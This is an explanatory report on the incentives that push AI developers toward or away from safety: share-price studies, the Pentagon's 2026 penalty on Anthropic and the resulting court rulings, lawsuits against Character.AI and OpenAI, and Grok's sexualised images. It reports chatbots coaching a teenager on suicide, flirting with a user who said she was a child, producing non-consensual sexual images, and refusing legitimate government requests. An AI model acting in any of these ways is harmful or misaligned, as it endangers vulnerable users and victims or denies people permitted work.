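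A model that is safer for a buyer can be more dangerous for everyone else. According to *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026), developers have to stop customers from switching to open-weight models, which anyone can download. Such models can be cheaper to run, and some people consider them safer. A business that runs a model on its own computers can keep its data private. But the developer cannot withdraw a downloaded model, and a malicious user can remove its safeguards.

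A business will press its AI supplier harder for safety if it expects a failure to be expensive. Share prices can be used to estimate that expense. Most of the stock-market research covers companies that use AI rather than develop it, so it measures the pressure on developers' customers. Whether those customers then press developers for safety depends on their contracts and how easily they can change suppliers.

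### How much share prices fall after a failure

Economists estimate what a failure costs a company by comparing its share price with the price they would have expected without the failure. If the market rises 1 per cent over three days and a company that normally moves with it falls 2 per cent, the company's abnormal return is −3 per cent. Researchers average this figure over many incidents because unrelated news also moves each company's share price.

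Song, Deng and Wang (*Are companies better off with AI?*, 2024) applied this method to 120 failures of AI services at listed companies. They found that failures reduced the companies' value, with larger effects for small companies and recent failures. Failures of accuracy had the largest effect, followed by safety, privacy and fairness. Roughly, the effect was larger for failures that harm the buyer than for those that harm others. Inaccurate answers make the service worse for the people paying for it, whereas the victims of an unfair decision, such as rejected job applicants, are often not customers.

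*How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (Durongkadej, Hu and Wang, 2024) reports a much larger average loss of 21 per cent after AI incidents. It covers only five US companies, however, so one extreme loss could account for most of that average. The companies with incidents also had weaker cash flow and a higher risk of bankruptcy than others, so investors may have been selling their shares for other reasons. The rest of the financial industry lost 0.13 per cent over three days, which would give a rival bank little reason to become more careful.

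Older research on cyberattacks shows how easily such findings can mislead. *Prioritizing Investments in Cybersecurity* (Celeny, Maréchal and colleagues, 2024) examined incidents at North American companies from 2012 to 2022 and found that share prices fell by an average of 0.89 per cent. Under the usual statistical tests, this looked like very strong evidence that cyberattacks reduce a company's value, but after two corrections the fall was no longer statistically significant.

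One correction allows for the fact that share prices swing more widely around an incident. The other allows for similarities between the companies, whose shares tend to move together, so that 100 incidents provide less information than 100 unrelated events would. If n share-price reactions have an average correlation of ρ with one another, the true margin of error is larger than the simple one by a factor of

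√(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If 120 incidents had a correlation of only 0.05 with one another, a figure chosen for illustration, the standard error would be 2.6 times as large. A result that seemed to be 3.5 standard errors from zero, and so almost certainly real, would be only 1.3 standard errors away, which chance could easily explain. An average from 120 AI failures is therefore convincing only if it allows for this correlation.

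After the corrections, data breaches still cost companies an average of 1.3 per cent of their value, or $1.9 billion, and incidents at healthcare companies cost 5.2 per cent, or $1.2 billion. A hospital chain choosing an AI supplier therefore has a good financial reason to ask how the supplier protects patient records. Celeny and colleagues found no such evidence of losses from ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock a company's files and demand payment. Investors apparently do not treat every security failure as a serious loss, even at companies they own.

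### How investors price risks in advance

Investors may also value a company less if they expect it to handle AI badly, even before anything goes wrong. Ceccarelli and Wang (*The Social Risks of Generative AI*, 2026) looked for this effect in the two weeks around the release of ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, when many investors first took generative AI seriously. They sorted US companies by existing ratings of how well they managed environmental, social and governance risks. Shares in the lowest-rated fifth lost 2.9 per cent after allowing for the market's movement, while those in the highest-rated fifth gained about 1 per cent.

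Most of the difference came from the lowest-rated companies. After adjusting for industry, size and other characteristics, Ceccarelli and Wang found that these companies did 2.3 percentage points worse than those in the middle, while ratings above the middle made no clear difference. Investors seem to have penalised poor risk management but given little extra reward for excellent risk management.

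Several details suggest that AI was the reason. The gap between low- and high-rated companies was much wider among those most exposed to AI, judged by their staff, the kind of work they did and the data they held. Of the rating's environmental, social and governance parts, only the social part mattered, and data privacy and security showed one of the strongest links. Options that pay out if a share price collapses also became relatively more expensive for the low-rated companies, but analysts' profit forecasts for the two groups did not diverge. Ceccarelli and Wang conclude that investors wanted a higher return for bearing the risk of a disaster and had not lowered their expectations of ordinary profits.

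Investors penalise a company simply by demanding a higher return. A company expected to earn $100 million a year indefinitely is worth $1.25 billion if investors require an 8 per cent return, but only $1 billion if they require 10 per cent. At the lower value, raising money by selling shares costs the existing owners more. New shareholders earn the higher return, provided the disaster investors fear doesn't happen.

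In 2023 and 2024, shares in low-rated companies with high exposure to AI returned more than those in high-rated, equally exposed companies. A portfolio that bought the low-rated shares and bet against the high-rated ones gained about 55 per cent, while the same strategy gained about 16 per cent among companies less exposed to AI. Ceccarelli and Wang regard the larger gain as compensation for risk, but investors could also have overreacted in 2022 and later corrected their mistake. The AI-exposed portfolio had only about 40 companies on each side, so a few unusual ones could have greatly affected its gain.

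The study also tested what happened when OpenAI's board briefly removed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, amid reported disagreements over safety. Poorly rated companies again did worse than others, especially if they were heavily exposed to AI. A dispute inside one developer thus affected companies that merely used AI. But Ceccarelli and Wang excluded technology companies, so neither test shows whether investors penalise a careless developer. The strong role of data privacy also suggests that investors were worried mainly about harm for which customers and regulators would penalise a company.

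Shen (2026), in *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, asked which AI risks investors care about. Shen collected 7,787 *Wall Street Journal* articles from 2016 to 2025 that mentioned both AI and risk, used a computer program to group them into topics, and compared the topics with a standard list of seven kinds of AI risk. From this, Shen built daily measures of news about four kinds of risk: privacy and security, misinformation, malicious use, and social and environmental harm. Shen then tested whether shares that moved with each kind of news earned unusual returns.

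Only the misinformation measure gave a reliable result. Shares that tended to rise with it earned about half a percentage point more per month than shares that tended to fall with it, after adjusting for other known influences on returns. But the measure peaked when newspapers covered AI policy, such as the European Union's AI Act, US executive orders and developers' voluntary promises. Shen concludes that it probably reflects how clear AI policy was. On that reading, investors were responding to the prospect of regulation rather than to misinformation itself, which was part of the same news.

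Shen could not test whether investors care about failures of AI systems themselves, the category closest to most developers' safety work, because none of the news topics matched its definition closely enough to provide a usable measure. The method would also miss penalties for individual companies, such as a sharp fall in a careless company's shares after an accident. Investors can protect themselves against trouble at one company by owning shares in many, so they usually demand extra returns only for risks that affect much of the market at once.

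### Selling shares in AI developers

Public share sales test investors' attitudes to developers more directly. Anthropic's November 2026 sale succeeded even though its prospectus warned of "existential risks to humanity". The warning may still have led some investors to pay less.

Companies selling shares in the United States have to disclose serious risks, and a clear warning makes it harder for disappointed investors to sue. A developer could therefore include a warning without intending to change anything. Even an investor who believed it would have little reason to pay less for the shares because of the risk to other people, since shareholders can lose only what they invested.

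Investors have stronger reasons to care about speed. Mills wrote in September 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares at valuations of several trillion dollars, and that they needed steadily better models to justify those prices. She cited a Goldman Sachs forecast that the industry will spend more than $7 trillion on expanding AI over the next five years, which developers will have to earn back by outpacing their competitors. Former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo told her that the companies should stop using their vast computing power to improve models. Few investors who bought shares hoping for rapid growth would welcome that, and AI stocks fell that month when the leaders of several developers called for a slowdown.

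OpenAI said in September that it would not go public in 2026 while it continued its safety efforts, according to ABC News. If safety was the main reason, the company gave up early access to a great deal of money, and this would be one of the more expensive safety decisions any developer has announced. But the explanation is OpenAI's own, and companies postpone share sales for many reasons, including doubts about the price they would get. The delay also makes models safer only if the company uses the time to do so. And it only partly relieves the pressure to grow, because OpenAI's private investors want a return too.

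Anthropic's listing will make investors' preferences easier to study. Google and Meta are already listed, but their other businesses make it hard to isolate the effect of an AI failure on their share prices. Anthropic's share price depends almost entirely on its models. Researchers could compare how far it falls after a leak of customers' data with how far it falls after an incident of similar size that harms only people who aren't customers. A much larger fall after the leak would suggest that investors were rewarding the company for protecting its customers rather than the public.

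## The Pentagon's penalty on Anthropic, and what other developers did

In early 2026 the Pentagon pressed Anthropic to drop its last two limits on military use of its Claude models. When the company refused, the Trump administration tried to cut it off from the whole federal government and from every business that supplies the armed forces, a penalty no other customer could impose. Officials publicly tied the penalty to the company's conduct, so its leaders knew the reason for it. This makes the case a good test of the incentive argument, although here the government was penalising a developer for keeping a restriction.

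### The two restrictions

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and for most of that time the relationship went well. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) that Anthropic had received a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 the company also won a two-year Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million.

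The commercial version of Claude has three layers of protection. Anthropic trains the model to follow human intentions, monitors its use and sometimes blocks harmful activity, and forbids certain applications in a usage policy. Claude Gov, the version for national-security users, has a weaker monitor that cannot intervene and records risk scores Anthropic cannot see. The military's usage policy allowed offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but it always barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Lin called this policy "a purely contractual limit", because Anthropic could neither enforce it technically nor see directly how the Pentagon used the model.

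In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing whether to add Claude to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's internal AI portal. The Pentagon told Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, on surveillance and weapons. The prospect of a larger military role apparently led Anthropic to loosen its terms before anyone threatened a penalty.

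Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the remaining restrictions in emails to Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering. Anthropic believed Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be serious. On surveillance, it argued that existing law was not written for what AI makes possible, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

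Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* reports that Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell denied any interest in the two uses Anthropic had ruled out: mass surveillance of Americans, which he said was illegal, and weapons that operate without human involvement. If so, the restrictions would have barely limited what the military did, and the real disagreement was over who had the final say. In a memo of January 9, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every Pentagon contract for AI services, so an exception for Anthropic would have broken a general rule.

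### From ultimatum to blacklist

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said many other suppliers had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Lin later pointed out that the first threat treated Anthropic as a danger, while the second treated it as essential to national security.

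Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and barred companies that do business with the military from any commercial dealings with Anthropic, including those unrelated to defence. OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours, according to the Associated Press' *Judge* (2026).

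The formal justification came afterwards, in a four-page risk memo by Michael dated March 2. Hegseth made the designation the next day under two laws. On March 4, Michael emailed Amodei to say they were "very close" to agreeing on a new contract. As of September, Anthropic was the only American company ever to have received the designation, according to Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*.

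### Two courts, two answers

Because Hegseth had used two laws, Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9.

| | San Francisco | Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court, Judge Rita Lin | Federal appeals court, panel of three judges |
| What Anthropic challenged | A designation under defence procurement law, Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's ban on dealings with contractors | A designation under a 2018 law on supply chain security |
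| First decision | March 26: Lin blocks the measures | April 8: the panel refuses to suspend the designation |
| Main ruling | August 27: Lin rules the measures unlawful and strikes down the designation | September 25: the panel upholds the designation, 2–1 |
| Latest position | The government's appeal against the March order was still open in October | Anthropic asked the full court on October 13 to rehear the case |

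Lin's ruling depended on whether the government really feared sabotage. The procurement law defines a supply chain risk as the risk that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a national security system. Michael had warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. But undisputed evidence showed that Anthropic cannot reach, alter or shut down a model once it is running on the Pentagon's systems. The government's lawyers then argued that the company might tamper with a future version. They also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are opaque.

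That left the government's distrust of Anthropic, which it based largely on the company's public criticism. Lin concluded that officials had violated the First Amendment by trying to make an example of a critic. She also found that they had denied Anthropic a fair hearing before punishing it and had not explained which milder measures they had considered. She stressed that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier. In March she had written that if its concern was the chain of command, it "could just stop using Claude", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*. Michael called the March decision "a disgrace" and claimed that it contained dozens of factual errors.

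The Washington majority, Judge Gregory Katsas joined by Judge Neomi Rao, found instead that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic rejected a contract term the department considered essential, not because the company supported AI regulation (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). The majority also found that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. Katsas wrote that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down unexpectedly and cause important operations to fail, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

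Lin had found similar incidents less alarming. When Claude refused some requests at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025, the agency was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The government also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in a military operation, but Amodei had told the Pentagon before the penalty that the company did not object to that use.

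The Washington ruling matters more for model safety, because the majority treated a model's own refusals as part of a security risk. A developer that wants military contracts now has a reason to train its models to refuse less. Whether that makes a system less safe depends on which refusals disappear, since a model that refuses a legitimate request in the middle of a rescue is also dangerous.

Anthropic is still under the Washington designation, which bars the military and its contractors from using Claude, Stanciuc reports. The company's request for a rehearing was still pending in November, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably take the case, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

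### Who should decide on lawful military uses

The best argument for the Pentagon's position is that voters can remove a president who misuses a weapon, but not the chief executive of a software company. Katsas wrote that the President and the defence secretary must decide how to balance the competing risks. A supplier's restrictions can also be impractical in a crisis. Michael told the court that Anthropic's leaders had said at a meeting in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to request an exception to one of its restrictions.

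In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, Thayer (2026) similarly argues that the military faces operational uncertainty if it depends on a supplier that keeps control over lawful uses of its product. But he accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business.

This is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy from another company, which Anthropic had offered to help it do, but a much weaker reason to forbid a company that makes army boots from using Claude for its accounts, as Hegseth's original order would have done. A narrower ban on contractors is easier to defend because contractors build Claude into products they sell to the military, so the Pentagon could cancel its own agreement with Anthropic and still depend on Claude.

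A clause permitting all lawful uses leaves the limits to Congress and the courts, which normally set them in a democracy. This works less well if the law is out of date, and Anthropic objected to surveillance because it thought the law was. It objected to autonomous weapons mainly because it considered them unreliable, and a lawful order to use an unreliable weapon can still kill the wrong people.

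Anthropic knows less about warfare than the Pentagon does but more about how Claude fails. At a hearing in July, government lawyers argued that AI models are too enormous and opaque for the Pentagon to evaluate as it would a piece of hardware, the Associated Press reports. They were explaining why the military must be able to trust its suppliers. But a buyer that cannot fully check a product also has reason to listen when the manufacturer warns that it isn't ready.

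### What the penalty cost

The Pentagon agreement was worth at most $100 million a year, or about 1 per cent of Anthropic's annualised revenue at the end of 2025. The company was more worried about losing other customers. Its executives told the court that if all the measures stood, revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related clients would fall by 50 to 100 per cent, and total 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars".

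They also said that one customer had paused a $15 million deal and that others had attached new conditions to deals worth $80 million. More than 100 business customers had contacted Anthropic with concerns. One partner had replaced Claude with a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

The two sums add up to $95 million, less than a twentieth of even a $2 billion loss, and Anthropic could still have completed those deals. The larger figure was Anthropic's own forecast, made when it needed to convince a judge that it would suffer serious harm. According to Lin's order, the government offered no evidence against the forecast. But it was never fully tested, because the broadest measures lasted less than five weeks before the March order took effect, although the narrower Washington designation remained in force. By September, Reuters was reporting Anthropic's claim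 that the Pentagon's action had already cost it billions, which goes further than the forecast.

The government's lawyers replied that Anthropic's valuation had risen and that the company had kept its federal contracts. Lin attributed this to her order, which had restored the earlier situation. Anthropic's revenue grew about twelvefold in the year to the third quarter of 2026, so the penalty did not stop the company from growing. But that figure doesn't measure how much more Anthropic would have earned without the penalty.

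The Washington judges were less worried about the harm to Anthropic. In April they refused to suspend the designation, describing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company". They gave more weight to the danger of judges managing the military's AI supply during a war.

The lasting commercial damage may depend on how cautious contractors are. After the September ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome suggested that contractors consider whether to stop using Anthropic products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. Stopping might be simpler for a contractor than proving that Claude had no part in its military work, so the penalty could reach further than the law requires.

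Anthropic also had some protection because the government still wanted its technology. In April, while the Pentagon was defending the designation in court, Amodei and White House officials discussed working together on Mythos, the company's powerful cybersecurity model. Lin cited news reports that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun deploying it. Another developer could reasonably conclude that the best protection against a government penalty is a model the government cannot do without. That encourages developers to make their models more capable, whether or not they also make them safer.

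### The reaction of consumers

Some consumers sent the opposite signal. After OpenAI announced its Pentagon deal, deletions of the ChatGPT app rose 295 per cent in a day, and Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store. Many of these consumers seem to have cared about harm to others, whereas the customers in the previous section mostly rewarded protection for themselves. But American users might also have worried that the government would use AI to watch them.

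The 295 per cent rise was in daily deletions, which normally involve a small share of users. Suppose 100 million people have an app and one in 2,000 deletes it on an ordinary day. A rise of 295 per cent would increase deletions from 50,000 to 197,500. The additional 147,500 people are about 0.15 per cent of users, so deletions would have to stay at that level for a week to remove an extra 1 per cent. These figures are invented, but ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of weekly users, so even a large one-day rise in deletions could leave it with most of them.

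A one-day figure also can't show how long the shift lasted. People can delete an app and keep using the website, or reinstall the app a week later. An App Store ranking reflects recent downloads, not the total number of users. Establishing a lasting change would require months of data on active users and paid subscriptions, and researchers would have to separate that change from Claude's growing popularity as a coding tool.

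The protest may still have influenced OpenAI. Within days, the company announced revised terms under which the Pentagon would not intentionally use its systems for domestic surveillance of Americans. Incentives appear to have favoured a restriction in this case, and the change came much faster than any court ruling. But customers, staff and outside critics all objected at once, so there is no good way to tell whose objections mattered most.

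The revision also does not address Anthropic's concern that an AI system might collect more about Americans than its user intended, because it prohibits only intentional surveillance. And like any contractual promise, it works only if the customer keeps it or someone can detect a breach.

### What other developers accepted

OpenAI's original deal came too soon after the penalty to be much of a response to it. Companies rarely negotiate a military contract from scratch in a few hours, and the Pentagon had been demanding an "any lawful use" clause since January. Before he punished Anthropic, Hegseth had also said that other suppliers did not share its concerns. OpenAI would probably have accepted similar terms even without the penalty, though Anthropic's sudden exclusion made the deal more valuable.

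Accounts conflict over the safeguards in OpenAI's deal. In an internal memo that later leaked, Amodei dismissed the "safety layer" that OpenAI and the Pentagon had reportedly agreed on as "safety theater". He was criticising a competitor hours after losing the Pentagon's business, so he was hardly neutral. The contract documents that Biddle obtained included a request for "minimal refusal rates", but OpenAI says it rejected that clause.

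On May 1 the Pentagon announced agreements with seven technology companies, later eight, covering "lawful operational use" of their AI, a phrase close to the wording Anthropic had refused. This wording does not prove that the other companies abandoned their safeguards, and it is poor evidence about how safe their models are, because a developer can accept broad contract terms and still train its model to refuse certain requests or send its own engineers to monitor the system.

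The penalty also changed which developers supply the Pentagon. If the Pentagon had divided its use of AI equally among Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, their average July 2026 score on the Future of Life Institute's index would have been 1.90. Without Anthropic, it would be 1.65. By that measure, this selection effect is worse for safety, even if the other three developers did not change their conduct.

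The effect on people's safety depends on how the Pentagon uses the replacement models. Anthropic's refusal can keep Claude, but not other models, out of autonomous weapons. If the military uses a less reliable model for the same task, the danger rises. If it never builds such weapons, as Parnell's statement implied, the restriction would have prevented little direct harm.

### Whether the penalty scared other developers

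Many of Anthropic's supporters predicted that other companies would avoid setting or defending limits for fear of similar punishment. In its request for a rehearing, Anthropic argued that the Washington ruling puts US companies at risk of punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Trade associations for government contractors told Lin that their members feared the same treatment. A group of 38 employees of major AI companies warned that the measures would discourage professional debate about AI's dangers.

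Lin accepted that the measures threatened to chill debate, but she did not have to find that any other developer had changed a safeguard. The legal test is whether the government's conduct would discourage "a person of ordinary firmness" from speaking, and the government did not dispute that it would. The trade associations reported disruption, including terminated contracts and frozen partnerships, but this came from businesses reconsidering their use of Claude, not from developers weakening their own models.

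There is also some evidence that the penalty did not deter everyone at other developers from supporting Anthropic. The Clearinghouse record of the San Francisco case shows that on the day Anthropic sued, employees of OpenAI and Google asked the court to let them support the company. However, they acted in a personal capacity, and their employers had much more government business to lose.

Anthropic kept its two restrictions at considerable financial risk, although it loosened its safety framework that same month. The company held that dropping the restrictions would erode the purpose for which it was founded. Developers with weaker convictions might respond differently, but so far there is little evidence that they have done so because of this case. The May agreements are not evidence of this, because the Pentagon demanded such terms before it penalized Anthropic.

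Better evidence would be internal documents showing why a developer dropped a planned restriction after February 27. Researchers could also compare how often each developer's government and commercial models refuse the same requests, before and after the penalty. If fear of punishment led developers to loosen their models, those with large federal contracts should have loosened them more than those without. This comparison would still miss restrictions that developers were too frightened to propose, because those would not appear in any contract.

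## Lawsuits, fines and binding rules

The Pentagon penalised Anthropic for keeping a restriction, but courts and regulators more often penalise developers for lacking one, usually after someone has been harmed. Three companies changed their chatbots under legal or regulatory pressure between October 2024 and January 2026, though journalists, politicians and customers were often demanding changes in the same weeks. New laws in Europe, California and New York set duties that apply before any harm occurs.

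### Character.AI and the end of open-ended chat for minors

Character.AI lets people talk to AI characters created by the company or by other users. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued it over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, who had grown attached to one of its chatbots. The same day, the company introduced changes meant to stop minors from having sexual conversations with its characters, according to eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors*.

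Redesigning a chatbot takes more than a day, so Character.AI had probably either expected a lawsuit, since Setzer had died eight months earlier, or planned the changes for other reasons.

A much larger change came a year later. On October 29, 2025, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18 by November 25 and limit them to two hours a day in the meantime. By the time of the announcement, a judge had refused to dismiss Garcia's case, other families had sued, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, was asking seven companies how their chatbots affected children. According to *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits* (Nolan, 2025), the company cited regulators' questions as one reason for its decision. Its chief executive, Karandeep Anand, denied that it was responding to specific safety concerns.

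The press had given the company other reasons. Nolan describes reports of characters that imitated dead teenagers and, that same month, of one modelled on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein that kept flirting with a reporter who had told it she was a child. Disney had also demanded that the company remove Disney characters.

The FTC's questions alone cannot explain the ban, because Meta and OpenAI received them too and chose parental controls instead. Banning minors may have cost Character.AI less. *After teen death lawsuits, Character.AI will restrict chats for under-18 users* reports that fewer than 10 per cent of its 20 million monthly users said they were under 18, and that subscriptions started at about $8 a month. Kentucky, which sued the company in January 2026, is asking for at least $2,000 per violation, according to Legal Reader. A minor would have to subscribe for almost 21 years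 to pay that much. Character.AI could leave a market that carried large legal risk for little revenue, as chemical companies did when they stopped supplying implant makers.

In January 2026 Character.AI, its founders and Google agreed to settle Garcia's case and four others, according to Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*. No court therefore decided whether a chatbot's maker is liable for a user's suicide, so other developers did not learn from these cases what the law requires of them.

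Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, sent legal notices to four AI companion services in October 2025. None had meaningful age checks at the time. Character.AI introduced them for Australian users in early 2026 and removed chat for minors there. Chub AI withdrew from the country, Chai started charging for chats that had been free, and Nomi promised more age checks. Responses from four companies that received the same notices are better evidence of an incentive effect than one company's decision. But the notices may not have been the main cause, because new Australian rules on age-restricted material took effect in the same period, with penalties of up to A$49.5 million for ignoring an order to comply.

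It is less clear how many minors the ban protects. The Kentucky Attorney General's complaint, *Commonwealth of Kentucky v. Character Technologies* (2026), alleges that children can still reach open-ended chat by entering a false birthdate, and that Stories, a feature still open to minors, depicts explicit relationships and violence. These are a plaintiff's claims, and Character.AI replied that it had gone "much further than the law requires". Some teenagers may also have moved to more dangerous services. The law firm CMS reports that several small developers set up chatbots to attract those Character.AI had turned away, and that such services are generally far less safe. In that case, the ban would have improved Character.AI's own service, but a selection effect would have worked against that improvement by moving some users to less safe developers.

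The ban did not protect adults. Futurism found in March 2026 that the site still offered characters based on mass murderers. In May, Pennsylvania sued over a character that allegedly posed as a licensed doctor, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Sued by Pennsylvania for Unlawful Medical Practice* (2026). Meetali Jain, a lawyer for several of the families, called the ban a "good first step" but said it left in place the design features that make users of all ages emotionally dependent.

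### ChatGPT after the Raine lawsuit

The parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI on August 26, 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had acted as a "suicide coach" for their son. OpenAI published a promise to improve the same day (Belanger, 2025, *Critics slam OpenAI's parental controls while users rage*). Several changes followed.

| Date | Days after the lawsuit | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| September 2, 2025 | 7 | Announced parental controls and a plan to move distressed users to a reasoning model |
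| September 16, 2025 | 21 | Announced that ChatGPT would estimate users' ages |
| September 29, 2025 | 34 | Launched parental controls |
| January 20, 2026 | 147 | Began introducing age prediction |

According to *OpenAI, Meta Vow to Fix AI Chatbots for Distressed Teens*, OpenAI planned to change ChatGPT itself by switching distressed users to a model that reasons before it answers, whichever model they had chosen. Its parental controls, by contrast, help only teenagers whose parents use them. Parents who link their account to their teenager's can turn features off and ask for alerts about distress, as Yu (2025) explains in *OpenAI announces ChatGPT parental controls following family's lawsuit*.

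OpenAI had already been working on the problem. On the day of the lawsuit, it said that GPT-5, released on August 7, gave poor answers in mental-health emergencies over 25 per cent less often than GPT-4o, the model Raine had used. Other pressures arrived within weeks of the lawsuit. 404 Media's *ChatGPT will guess your age and might require ID for age verification* mentions a *Wall Street Journal* report about a man who committed a murder-suicide after ChatGPT indulged his paranoia. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who were reviewing OpenAI's plan to restructure its business, wrote to the company about child safety on September 5, and the FTC sent its questions six days later. Meta also promised changes for distressed teenagers, although the Raines had not sued it.

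OpenAI also had a commercial reason to predict users' ages, because identifying minors would let it loosen its rules for adults. In October 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults once age checks were in place. Customers had also recently pushed OpenAI in the opposite direction from the lawsuit. *AI Chatbots' Coming Age-Verification Headache* (2025), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, points out that users had just complained that GPT-5 was too cold, while the Raines blamed ChatGPT's conversational warmth for their son's death.

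The lawsuit most likely sped up work that OpenAI would have done anyway. The company's own test results suggest that the work had some effect. In October 2025 OpenAI reported that an updated GPT-5 behaved as intended in 91 per cent of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77 per cent for the August version, which cut the failure rate by about three-fifths. Clinicians hired by OpenAI judged that the update gave 52 per cent fewer undesirable answers than GPT-4o.

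Those figures are evidence of a real change in the model, but OpenAI chose the conversations and defined the right answers. They are also weak evidence of how many people the update protected. OpenAI estimated that 0.15 per cent of its weekly users have conversations that explicitly suggest suicidal plans, or 1.2 million people out of 800 million. Taking 9 per cent of that number would not give the number of people ChatGPT fails, because OpenAI deliberately tested the model on harder conversations than most.

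Independent evidence on age checks is less encouraging. *Actions Speak Louder Than Chats* (2026) reports 1,050 experiments in which researchers posed as users of different ages on ChatGPT and four other chatbots. When the user stated an age, a school year or a birthday, the chatbots estimated the age correctly 93 to 99 per cent of the time. None of them blocked users they had identified as under 13, although all five companies' policies exclude these children (Google makes an exception if a parent consents). The experiments ran in December 2025 and January 2026, mostly before OpenAI introduced age prediction, and did not test whether the chatbots gave teenagers gentler answers.

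US privacy law protects children under 13 on general websites only when the company has "actual knowledge" of their age, which gives a company a reason not to find out. Researchers saw chatbots insist that a user was not a child while answering with emojis and childish slang, and the law may contribute to this.

OpenAI later introduced a separate version, ChatGPT for Teens. Common Sense Media's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, written before the group had finished its tests, asks whether a frustrated teenager could get around the protections by logging out. State attorneys general sued OpenAI in June and October 2026, too late to have caused any of the changes in the table, but their lawsuits could still affect how strictly the company enforces those changes.

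### Grok's sexualised images

In late December 2025, users of X, Elon Musk's social network, began asking the chatbot Grok to undress people in photographs, and Grok posted the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

Regulators in Britain and the EU contacted the company within days. On January 9, 2026, xAI limited image generation on X to paying subscribers, which made users easier to identify but did not stop the images. Indonesia and Malaysia then blocked Grok. On January 12 Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened a formal investigation under a law that allows fines of up to 10 per cent of worldwide revenue. Two days later California's attorney general began another investigation. X announced the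 same day that Grok's account would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothes, even for subscribers.

Later that month, Reuters reporters tested Grok by uploading photographs of themselves and one another and telling it that the people pictured had not consented. Grok still produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 requests (82 per cent) in the first round and 29 of 43 (67 per cent) in the second. With so few requests, chance could explain the whole difference. ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama refused similar requests.

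The reporters were using the Grok chatbot, where only the user sees the result. On X, where everyone could see the images, Grok's account had largely stopped producing them. This protected people from public humiliation, but a user could still make an image privately and post it elsewhere.

xAI probably had not already planned these restrictions. The company had been promoting a "spicy" setting for sexual videos since August 2025, and Musk at first joked about the images. Outside pressure is therefore a more convincing explanation here than in OpenAI's case. But the victims' complaints, the press coverage and the regulators' threats all came within about two weeks, so it is impossible to say how much of the change was due to the law.

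### What the laws on general-purpose models require

The lawsuits and investigations in these three cases relied mostly on general laws about dangerous products, consumer protection and online content. Newer laws apply specifically to companies that train large AI models.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, give downstream firms the information they need, respect copyright and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of models that pose a "systemic risk" must also test them, including by trying to make them misbehave, and must reduce any serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations.

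A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how developers can meet these duties. Developers that sign it agree to write a safety framework, send the EU's AI Office a report on each new model and, in most cases, bring in outside evaluators. Those that don't sign must show in some other way that they comply with the Act.

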